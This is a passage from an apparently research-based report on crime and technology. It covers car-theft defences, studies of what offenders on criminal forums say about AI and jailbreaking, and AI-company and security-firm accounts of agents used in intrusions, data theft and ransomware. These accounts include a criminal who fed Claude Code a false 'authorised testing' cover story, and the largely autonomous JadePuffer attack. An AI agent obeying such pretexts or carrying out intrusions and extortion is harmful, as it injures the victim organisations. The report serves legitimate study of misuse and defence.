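An organisation that loses money to a crime has a reason to pay for a defence. The phone industry lost money to cloning and stopped it far sooner than handset theft, which cost its customers. British banks improved their defences against push payment fraud once they had to refund victims. American SIM swapping counts against this predictor, because customers bore most of the loss and the window was still the shortest in the table.

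When a crime has a control point, defenders don't have to persuade millions of people to protect themselves. Of the seven crimes that scored 0 because they have a clear control point, five now have an effective defence, compared with two of the other six. Phone cloning is the clearest case, because every cloned call had to pass through a carrier. Online card fraud and M-Pesa fraud still lack an effective defence, even though a bank or phone company handles every payment. The company can block payments, but that is of limited use when it can't tell fraudulent ones from legitimate ones.

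Slow replacement of old equipment lengthens the defence lag because a new product protects only the people who have it. British chip cards, for example, could not give full protection abroad until other countries had chip readers. But the speed of replacement can matter only once defenders have something that works. Only three of the eight crimes with nothing to replace have an effective defence, compared with four of the five where users needed new equipment or had to set something up. Many of those eight crimes rely on deceiving people, and nobody has found a device that reliably prevents that.

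### Cars and the immobiliser

Cars were not used to choose these predictors, so they are a fairer test. A car is valuable, and its owner bears the loss if it is stolen, directly or through insurance. In a 1992 survey of thieves in Greater Manchester, 20% said they could get into a car and drive off within 30 seconds. Cars also last for many years. All this suggests a long window, but a thief usually has to start the engine, which is a possible control point.

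Cars appeared in Britain in the 1890s, and recorded thefts stayed low until the 1960s. The misuse lag may be decades shorter than the roughly 70 years these dates suggest, because until 1968 the statistics left out stolen cars that the police recovered. London's police were already worried about car theft in 1918.

*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the UK Home Office, traces the history of defences against car theft. West Germany required steering locks on all cars, old and new, in 1961, and thefts fell by 20% in three years. Britain required them only on new cars, and thefts kept rising, though eventually no faster than the number of vehicles. Thefts peaked in 1993. By then, manufacturers had begun to fit electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key.

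Immobilisers reached the market at about the same time in all seven countries studied, but spread at different speeds. The European Union made them compulsory on new cars in 1998, Australia in 2001 and Canada in 2007, while the United States never did. Morgan and colleagues estimated when half the vehicles in each country had an immobiliser, then compared police figures for the five years before and after that point.

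| Country | Half protected | Vehicle theft, before | Vehicle theft, after | Burglary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

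The burglary column is a useful check because immobilisers don't prevent burglary. If all crime had been falling, burglary should have fallen about as much as vehicle theft, but in the Netherlands and the United States it clearly did not. The evidence is weaker for Britain, where both crimes were already falling quickly. Fewer than 5% of vehicles in England and Wales had an immobiliser when thefts peaked in 1993, so immobilisers can't have started the decline. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute a quarter to a half of the total fall to them.

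*Why did Crime Drop?*, by Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni, gives security a larger role. It tests 17 explanations for the fall in crime across rich countries and concludes that only better security passes every test. Explanations based on a shrinking supply of offenders, for example, don't easily explain why phone theft and online crime rose while other crimes fell. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 1993 date.

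The Dutch study has a stronger design. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, followed 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. Immobilisers became standard on different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the researchers could compare cars of the same age in the same year with and without the device. They estimated:

ln(theft rate) = β × immobiliser + calendar year + age of car + model + year of manufacture

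Each term after the first controls for one rival explanation. The calendar year term, for example, accounts for anything that affected all cars at once, such as better policing. β is then the effect of the immobiliser, provided no other security feature arrived on the same models at the same time. That assumption is reasonable because central locking and alarms spread much more gradually.

Cars with an engine immobiliser had a 72% lower risk of theft. Older cars without one had a 26% higher risk once protected versions were on the market, though that estimate is imprecise. Van Ours and Vollaard subtract the increase from the reduction to get a net reduction of 46%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers this to 40% and finds that preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars with the device at €50 each, or €1,700 per theft prevented.

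The same estimates show why renewal matters so much. Suppose every car had the same risk before the device arrived, and the device's effectiveness and the 26% displacement stay the same as more cars are protected. With half the cars protected, thefts would be 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.77 of their old level, a fall of 23%. With 90% protected, they would be 0.9 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.38, a fall of 62%.

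Owners did little to speed up the spread of car security. In a 2005 survey, almost 90% of Dutch car owners had added no security device to their car. Western Australia had to subsidise retrofits and later made them compulsory. Britain and the United States published lists of the most stolen models to pressure manufacturers, but protection spread just as fast in countries without such lists. The legal requirement for immobilisers made a bigger difference. The share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% to 100% between 1994 and 1998.

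The American dates are less certain. Morgan and colleagues estimate that half of American vehicles had immobilisers by 2006, while van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third had them some four years later. If the lower figure is right, American thefts fell sharply well before half the fleet was protected, so 50% is not the threshold it appears to be.

Evidence from car theft also supports the idea of a control point. An immobiliser blocks the one step a thief must complete to drive a car away, whereas a thief who only wants the contents can get in through any door or window. An earlier study that Morgan and colleagues cite found that the best combinations of security cut theft of cars by a factor of up to 25, but theft from cars by a factor of about 6.5.

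The exposure window for car theft was about 40 years, counting from the 1960s to 2000, which is longer than any in the table. An observer using the predictors would have expected a long window, but not specifically one of 40 years.

### What happened when knowledge spread

An American case comes close to isolating the effect of criminals' skill. In 2015, only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines had immobilisers as standard, compared with 96% for other manufacturers. HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), from an insurance research institute, shows that theft claims for the two brands were still close to the national average until 2020. Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. Claims for the most exposed cars eventually passed 37 a year per 1,000 insured vehicles, while the average for all manufacturers stayed below 3.

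The cars, their resale value and their lack of protection were the same before and after the videos. The pandemic may have contributed to the rise, but it affected other brands too. A weakness can therefore go unused for years and then be routinely exploited within months, without anyone inventing anything new.

The manufacturers released a software fix in February 2023. Theft claims for updated cars were 46% lower than for similar cars without the update, after HLDI adjusted for model, location and driver. Owners who update may park more carefully, which would make the fix look more effective than it was. Vandalism claims were 50% higher for updated cars, possibly because thieves damaged cars they then failed to start. Even though the fix was only software, owners had to bring in their cars to get it, and by the end of 2024 Hyundai had updated only 41% of eligible cars.

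### Keyless theft

Immobilisers stopped most car thieves for about two decades. Glantz, Williams and Greig report in *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK* that British vehicle theft fell for 20 years until 2013 and then rose by 75% in a decade. Many newer cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's electronic key nearby, and thieves use devices that manipulate the key's signal.

Keyless theft can't account for the whole rise, because motorcycle thefts rose first. In London, they rose by 44% between 2012 and 2014, while car thefts fell by 15%. Crime Survey for England and Wales figures, published in Parallel Parliament's *Motor Vehicles* (2024), suggest that thieves manipulated the signal to enter 13% of stolen vehicles in 2018/19, 36% in 2019/20 and 40% in 2022/23. Each figure is based on about 50 thefts, so the 2022/23 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 53%. Chance can't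 easily explain the jump from 13%, but it could explain the difference between 36% and 40%. Insurance Journal's *UK Car Theft Crisis Pits Manufacturers Against High-Tech Gangs* (2025) gives 58% for 2023/24.

The new crime has a different kind of offender. An industry researcher quoted in Honest John's *International scale of UK's stolen vehicle problem revealed* (2025) says that casual theft and joyriding have all but disappeared. Gangs steal expensive cars to order for buyers abroad, and the ready-made devices often cost more than £20,000, according to The Sun (Malaysia). That price keeps out teenagers, but a gang that can export dozens of cars will soon recover it. Skill and cash-out are therefore linked, because an offender needs a reliable buyer more as the crime becomes harder.

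The loss still falls mainly on drivers and their insurers. Manufacturers have responded with keys that switch off their signal when not in use, but these too protect only the cars that have them. Auto Express' *Keyless car theft devices outlawed at last* reports that Britain made it a crime to possess or supply keyless theft devices in 2026. Recorded vehicle offences fell by 7% in the year to June 2026, according to the ONS. But at least half of that year came before the law, and the total includes theft from vehicles, so the gap for keyless theft is best treated as still open.

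### Technologies that criminals mostly ignored

The table includes only crimes that became serious problems. This selection bias can hide a predictor as easily as exaggerate one. None of the 13 crimes scored 0 for cash-out. If crimes without a cash-out never become routine, they never enter the table, and cash-out will look unimportant even though it is essential. Looking at technologies that people expected criminals to exploit would be the way to check this.

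When British banks introduced contactless cards in 2007, people feared that thieves would walk through crowds with a card reader and charge the cards in people's pockets. This kind of theft did not become common, although fraud on stolen contactless cards did. Millions of cards were exposed and the equipment was cheap, but a thief would have needed a merchant account in someone's name to collect the money. A bank could take the money back from that account, and each payment was capped at a small sum.

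In 2015 two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep through its internet connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Criminals have not made a business of such attacks. This one took rare expertise and the recall fixed the vulnerability, but it is also hard to see who would have paid an ordinary criminal to do it. Car thieves ignored it but paid thousands of pounds for devices that let them drive a car away and sell it.

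Both cases suggest that misuse becomes routine only when criminals can cash out, although two examples chosen from memory do little to offset 13. They also weaken the case that exposure and ease of attack can predict the length of the gap on their own.

A third case shows that the label "ignored" can be provisional. In 2016, Morgan and colleagues found that tools for defeating immobilisers were easy to buy online but that few thieves seemed to use them. They offered four possible reasons: there were fewer would-be thieves, the cost and planning deterred opportunists, other security such as cameras kept thieves away, or word had not spread yet. They considered the last the most worrying. Electronic theft became routine within a few years, so it would have been wrong to conclude in 2016 that criminals had little use for the technology.

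### How far to trust the pattern

Thirteen crimes are too few to separate six predictors. If six useless predictors each had an independent 10% chance of seeming to fit, at least one would seem to fit 47% of the time. The clearest contrast in the table is for control points, where five of seven windows have closed, compared with two of the other six. If the scores were shuffled at random, a difference at least that large in the same direction would appear about one time in five. The crimes are also not independent, since many share the same banks, phone networks and offenders.

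The dates add further uncertainty, because the windows for handset theft and spam depend on which defence counts as effective. Defences also tended to arrive together, as they did against ransomware, so the totals can't show which had the most effect. The Dutch car study avoids this problem because the law changed one feature of one group of cars. No study of phone, email or payment crime described so far has as strong a design.

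Ranked by the strength of the evidence behind them, the predictors come out in this order:

1. Speed of renewal has the best evidence, from the comparison of seven countries and the Dutch study, but it predicts only how long a defence that works will take to reduce crime.
2. Who bears the loss comes next. Phone companies and British banks both acted faster when the money was theirs, although neither case had a proper control group.
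3. Skill rests mainly on Hyundai and Kia. It is a single case, but few others changed what offenders knew while leaving almost everything else alone.
4. A control point fits both the table and the contrast between theft of cars and theft from them. The scores depend heavily on hindsight, and deception often gets past it.
5. Cash-out probably decides whether a crime becomes routine at all. The evidence that it affects how soon is poor.
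6. Value is the weakest. Before immobilisers became standard, thieves took new Dutch cars priced at about €50,000 four times as often as those at about €10,000, so it helps to predict which targets they choose. It does not predict when they will start.

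## What do criminals say among themselves about using AI?

Thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose sharply after videos showed how to steal them. If AI gave offenders a similar advantage, they would probably tell each other, sometimes on forums that researchers can read. Researchers have looked for such discussions in three studies, the largest by Hughes and colleagues at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde.

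### Finding the AI threads

Hughes and colleagues searched their archive of more than 100 million posts for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it). They kept every thread with at least one matching post, which gave them 808,526 threads. Of these, 97,895 began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The terms also included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads have little to do with AI, and the total is a poor measure of how much offenders discuss AI.

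They then used a topic model, a program that sorts texts by subject. It turns each thread into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups threads whose numbers are close together. It found 122 topics, and the researchers picked out 11 about AI. These 11 never contained more than 100 threads a month. The program leaves out threads that fit no group, and when the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI, it had left out 43.7% of the threads. The monthly counts are therefore too low, but they can still show when discussion of a subject rose or fell.

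Most of the findings come from close reading. Two researchers read 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had labelled as about vibe coding. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About 80% of the threads the language model picked were relevant, but its finer labels were almost always wrong. The researchers discarded its count of 106 threads in which someone used AI to overcome a barrier, for example. In the random threads, other uses of AI were far more common than coding, so the model's selection alone would have wrongly suggested that forum members mostly used AI for coding.

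### Coding help for people who can already code

On these forums, AI coding tools mainly replaced web searches, reference sheets and code copied from other people. The members who reported success could usually program already, and many were describing their day jobs or hobbies. They split the work into small, ordinary steps and could recognise mistakes. Beginners often ended up with code they couldn't fix.

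Beginners also had an easier option than AI, because forum members sell or give away scripts that already work. AI did not replace the forum as a place to learn either, because newcomers wanted company and a reputation as well as instruction.

An experiment on the models themselves is consistent with this. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured how much language models' answers would help someone commit fraud or cybercrime. When the testers put little effort into their requests, 88.5% of the answers scored low on actionability, meaning they gave a reader little to act on. The experiment covered only text conversations, so it can't show how much an agent would help by carrying out the steps itself.

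### "Dark AI"

Hughes and colleagues use "dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no guardrails and often claim to have retrained on hacking material. WormGPT is the best known. Until late 2024, developers advertised these products on most of the major forums, and journalists and security companies covered them heavily. Forum members mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. The researchers found no significant evidence that a beginner had used one to learn a skill or build a working tool.

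People who said they ran one dark AI product withdrew it and complained that the press had exaggerated what it could do. They said it was only an uncensored model that anyone could use, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. Discussion of dark AI declined from early 2024 as members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

Google found something similar with a later product, Xanthorox. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its seller described it as a custom AI running on private servers, but it relied on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google could therefore disable the accounts behind it. A few months earlier, Google had said that the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025. Both findings can be true if sellers offered more products with more features, but none was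 much better than the commercial models they ran on.

### Bots, search spam and romance scams

AI spread furthest among people who already made money by mass-producing cheap content. Search spammers fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising revenue. One forum member explained how to make hundreds of original-looking pages by copying entries from a business directory and having a language model turn them into sentences.

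From 2024, these spammers complained that their income was falling because people got answers from chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by using AI to publish even more, though they still had to edit the results by hand to avoid being pushed down the search rankings. Some also tried to influence what chatbots recommend. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on a niche subject, but this had not yet brought him any visitors.

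Bot operators used AI to vary what their accounts wrote and did. Platforms detect bots partly by looking for repetition, so text that differs every time is harder to catch. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence of this, but the AI use built on methods the operators already had, such as adding random delays.

In romance scams, offenders used AI to talk to more victims at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One described replying in a cloned voice in real time and occasionally faking a video call. Another warned that the bots were easy to spot if the victim asked a complicated question. Forum members also thought AI was taking away some of their business, because lonely people were turning to legitimate chatbots and people who had met many bots had become suspicious. Some scammers therefore held fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them.

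The business account of cybercrime predicts this order of adoption, since all of these trades already had customers or victims and a way to collect money. The posts are better evidence that members use AI than that they profit from it. Many found it helpful but still earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

### Where are the agents?

Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run a criminal business, for example to set up servers, manage botnets or cash out. They also found nobody selling such a service.

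They compare the evidence with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science-fiction series, sellers package agents as a ready-made criminal gang, and one person can do work that now takes several specialists. People would still have to maintain the system, and its owners would compete for the same infected computers, servers and customers. In "Vibercrime", the more modest future, offenders use AI for coding and simple automation. One programmer can look after more projects, and some beginners may enter the trade, but the business models stay the same.

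The posts from before 2026 are closer to vibercrime than to the Stand-Alone Complex, but they don't fully match it because beginners gained so little from AI. The researchers see traces of the Stand-Alone Complex only among the bot operators and search spammers, who were already using automation against the platforms' automated detection.

The discussion began to change in January 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the update. The extra seven months added about 77,000 threads, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years. A thread counted if it mentioned Claude even once, so much of this increase may only reflect how common the name had become.

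Forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and more people complained that AI-written projects had become hard to maintain. Members also mentioned agents more often, mainly for routine administration, maintenance and running bots.

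Few criminals seem to have become rich using AI. People announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that nobody would buy it. Prices for software work fell, and some fraudsters supplemented their income with low-paid manual jobs. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press release about the study, warns that job losses in IT could push skilled people towards crime.

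These changes make routine misuse harder to date. Someone who codes with Claude may be copying answers from a chatbot or using an agent that edits files and runs commands, and the study does not distinguish between the two. If most were using agents, offenders began routinely writing software with them in early 2026, about 14 months after Stein's record of agent tools begins. That would still not show when offenders began using agents to carry out the crime itself.

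### Do guardrails get in the way?

Forum members shared many successful jailbreaks in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. From late 2024, they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these models slower and less capable. By 2026, the jailbreaks for mainstream models had become more elaborate.

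Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails make misuse difficult enough to limit it on a large scale, even though determined people get around them. A jailbreak that lasts a week may satisfy someone who is curious, but it is too unreliable for a business that needs thousands of answers every day.

They also point to services that made fake nude images of real women. In 2023 one charged $1 for a single picture or $40 for 50, which suggests some customers couldn't easily make the images themselves. But the price is low, and one advertisement can't show a trend. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time to measure how well guardrails work. They contrast these services with the image generator Grok, which in early 2026 let ordinary users make sexualised pictures of real people with few restrictions.

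The complaints about jailbreaks are fairly good evidence that guardrails hinder criminals, because the people complaining wanted the guardrails to fail. But someone with a lasting jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, since publishing it helps the developer block it. Guardrails also do little about the most common uses, because a request for a website or an email-sorting program looks the same whoever makes it. And forcing offenders onto open-weight models will help less as those models improve.

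### What people said on vetted forums

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied a much smaller sample that included forums Hughes and colleagues could not see. Dupont's team worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after checks. An AI search tool found 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The team discarded threads about pornographic images, automated cryptocurrency trading and lists of free tools, and kept 163 threads with 2,264 messages from 21 forums.

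They also found that offenders preferred mainstream AI. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal products, followed by DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in 17. Members thought DeepSeek had weaker guardrails and Claude stronger ones, though the researchers did not test this. Fifty threads mentioned a total of 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several products as scams or jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots.

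Distrust was another obstacle. Members assumed that AI companies were monitoring their accounts and passing information to the police, and they suspected that criminal products contained hidden code to steal from buyers. Legitimate companies also worry about giving AI their data, but they can sue a supplier that steals it.

Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal use of AI was at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, at the very start of the diffusion curve and limited to a small group of innovators. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because the 163 threads they studied were chosen for their subject and so can't show what share of offenders used AI.

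Some people on these forums discussed more ambitious plans than members of the open forums did, such as agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. In May 2025 a seller on the vetted forum Exploit offered an AI caller that would phone victims in several languages and ask for their security codes. Nobody in the study confirmed that it worked, but the offer contrasts with the findings of Hughes and colleagues, who had seen hardly any practical discussion of voice fraud against companies or consumers.

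### Fraud talk on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues compared discussion of AI across six stages of fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, written between February 2018 and January 2026, from nine communities on the Dread forum. They assigned each community to one stage and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

| Stage | What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
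|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Cash-out and laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The first three stages, in which criminals prepare for a fraud, account for 97% of the AI mentions. Their communities are much larger, but size does not explain the whole difference. If people in the last two stages had mentioned AI as often as people trading card details did, they would have made about 17 mentions instead of eight.

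The delays after ChatGPT's release, 18 months in the banking community and 27 in the laundering community, are less reliable. If the banking community's three mentions had fallen at random over the 38 months between the release and the end of the data, the first would have come after month 18 about one time in seven. The laundering community's five mentions would rarely all come after month 27 if they were independent, but all five were comments, so they could have come from one conversation.

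The stage assigned to a post also depends on the community it appears in, not the action it describes. A post in the general fraud community explaining how AI helped someone deceive a victim counts under technique, although it describes the execution of a fraud. The search terms include neither "agent" nor "DeepSeek", so the counts can't show whether people discussed agents.

Many members of the laundering community probably knew about AI but didn't discuss using it for laundering, either because they saw no use for it or because they preferred not to talk about it. Of the community's 3,478 accounts, 985 had also posted in the hacking community, where AI had become an ordinary subject, though some may have posted there before ChatGPT was released.

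### Does silence mean that offenders aren't using agents?

A random sample can rule out a common practice more easily than a rare one. If 1% of the 97,895 threads had described agents running a criminal business, a random sample of 300 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. At 0.1%, or about 98 threads, it would have included none 74% of the time. The 20,000 further discussions make it much less likely that the researchers overlooked such threads, although only one person read them. The language model's mistakes matter less because the researchers didn't use its labels to count anything.

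Researchers who read criminal forums can't see what people never post. One forum member remarked that the few who succeed would never want to attract attention to their work. Dupont and colleagues add that some posters may be security analysts pretending to be criminals, so even the existing posts may not show what offenders think.

Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful technique would still have produced a visible secondary market in guides and services, and that anyone who could show real results with AI would gain status. Markets did appear for other things forum members wanted, such as cheap access to AI accounts and, in 2026, removing watermarks from AI-made images. The researchers found no similar market in agents, which suggests that forum members did not find agents as useful.

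Their argument is weaker for agents than for most criminal tools. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use legitimate companies' agents, which could already do much of the work. Criminals don't need to buy a product from other criminals when anyone can buy it from its maker. If van Wegberg and colleagues are right about custom work, a gang that wanted an agent tailored to its own business would probably build it or buy it privately. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram or YouTube.

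More signs of a market have since appeared. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more people on criminal forums have offered to hire or work with AI specialists. Sellers also advertised voice bots, some with favourable reviews, and a version of a well-known hacking tool that connects to Claude. Sophos sells security products and did not check whether these tools worked. Still, by Hughes and colleagues' own test, such offers are a reason to expect more criminal use than their 2025 sample suggests.

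Offenders also appear to have succeeded at least once without mentioning it in the posts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw. But the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and Google has high confidence that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw. They planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, so they had good reason not to mention it on a forum.

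## What do disrupted attacks and victims' reports show?

Offenders who say nothing on forums still leave evidence elsewhere. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, security firms record attacks on the computers they monitor, and victims report their losses. These records show agents doing far more criminal work than forum members described, but they rarely show whether the offenders made money.

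### Attacks that people directed

When AI has little autonomy, it helps make a tool and people commit the crime. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) cites a seller whom Anthropic caught in 2025 offering ready-made ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200. Those are asking prices, so they don't show how many kits were sold or whether any buyer collected a ransom.

An agent did much more of the work in a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). A criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

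The criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped break into networks, collected passwords and copied files. It analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, but were occasionally higher. Anthropic banned the accounts and does not report that any victim paid.

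Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to leak it. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

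People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic describes extortion demands and a shop for stolen card details, but no ransom payments. One attacker who extorted two companies also claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 from one and $5,000 from the other.

The affiliates also stole victims' AI account keys and ran attacks on one of them for about three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to come from a legitimate customer. Account checks offer little protection against this because the account is genuine.

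A Russian-speaking criminal in the same Anthropic report gave agents more freedom. He had previously stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5–2.5 million for it. In 2026 he found a way to get keys from one AI company's testing system, then had agents try similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wrote a file for each target setting the attack's limits, and agents searched for weaknesses and tested them in parallel. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

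### Attacks with little supervision

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), a study by the security company Check Point, found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Check Point could therefore observe attackers' work through their own control panels. Attackers typically set a goal and left AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

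Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* that agents in one campaign produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, or about 1,400 per target, without any instructions after the initial setup. These figures measure activity, not success or income. Mousicos adds that the agents still make mistakes and that experts think ordinary security precautions are enough for now.

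Counting installations can overstate the number of criminals, because professional testers and curious programmers may run ARTEX too, and one offender can run several copies. But a scan for open control panels misses anyone who hides theirs.

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned about criminal use of ARTEX (Eswar, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks*). The program disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub by then or soon after. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had found 8,427 exposed control panels by December, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some may belong to people who heard about ARTEX in the news and wanted to study it, but the removal didn't stop it from spreading.

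The security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the attacker behind what it considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. According to Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), the agent entered through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, collected passwords and moved on to a company's database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

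Clark bases the claim of autonomy mainly on how the agent handled errors. When a login failed, the agent found the probable cause, rewrote its code and had a working fix 31 seconds later. The code contained long explanations of its purpose, which people rarely write in commands they will use only once. The agent also reacted to text someone had planted for it to read, which suggests the first machine was a decoy.

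This evidence is convincing for the technical steps but weaker for the decisions before them. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where the agent got the database password. A person may have supplied the password and chosen the victim.

The attack was also a poor way to make money. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so a victim who paid could not have recovered the records. The bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's technical documentation, which a language model could have reproduced from its training data. The address works and has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, but Sysdig can't tell whether the attacker controls it.

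Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that JadePuffer returned to the same entry machine in July with purpose-built ransomware. It stored the keys in a form the attacker could unlock, which fixed part of the earlier problem. The ransomware was designed to encrypt trained AI models, among other files, and Clark estimates that rebuilding one model costs $75,000 to $500,000. When the agent could not download the ransomware in the usual way, it wrote six scripts in under six minutes, until one worked. But the attacker still gave victims only an email address, with no payment site and no threat to leak their data. Clark reports no payment in either attack.

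### State hackers and an activist

State hackers use agents in similar ways, but they don't need to make money from their attacks. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers' agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it evaded them. The operators intervened mainly to improve the automated workflows.

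It is unclear whether criminals followed spies in adopting AI agents. Anthropic reported the extortion of 17 organisations in August 2025, before it first reported a largely autonomous spying campaign in November. However, the spying campaign was more autonomous, and Anthropic says the campaign's methods have since spread to every type of attacker it investigates.

Anthropic also disrupted attacks by a French-speaking activist on political parties, media and think tanks in Europe. The activist worked alone, using agents and stolen AI keys, and targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. The activist put the stolen data into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement. Someone who wants to expose opponents rather than extort them doesn't need to turn stolen data into money, so an agent that can only break in and copy data can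 already do most of what the attack requires.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case studies show what agents can do for an offender, but not how common such use is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, come closer to measuring this by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They did not sample accounts at random but picked those with enough detail to classify the attackers' methods, so the sample probably overrepresents longer and more serious misuse. They also pooled criminals with state hackers.

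Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

risk = threat posed by the person + help given by the model + actual or potential impact

Guru and colleagues add the scores for the person, the model's help and impact so that they notice someone who has built working malware but not yet used it. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. For example, an account with invented scores of 25, 25 and 0 would total 50 by addition but 0 by multiplication. A high score therefore means that an account is worrying, even if it has not harmed anyone.

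The person's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The number of techniques an account used was about as weak a predictor, and using an agent rather than a chatbot made no clear difference. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

Using AI inside an already breached network best distinguished the high-risk accounts. The clearest sign was lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used AI for this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most of the others used AI for preparation, and 67% of all accounts used it to develop malware.

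This finding partly results from the scoring method, which gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement. Still, even among banned accounts with unusually detailed records, only 6.5% used AI for lateral movement.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The mix of techniques changed only slightly: searching for user accounts on victims' systems rose by about 9%, and building tools fell by 12%. If many accounts were already near the boundary between low and medium risk, a small change in behaviour could have moved many of them across it. Risk probably did rise, but the increase in the share likely exaggerates how much attackers changed.

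### Fraud with chatbots and deepfakes

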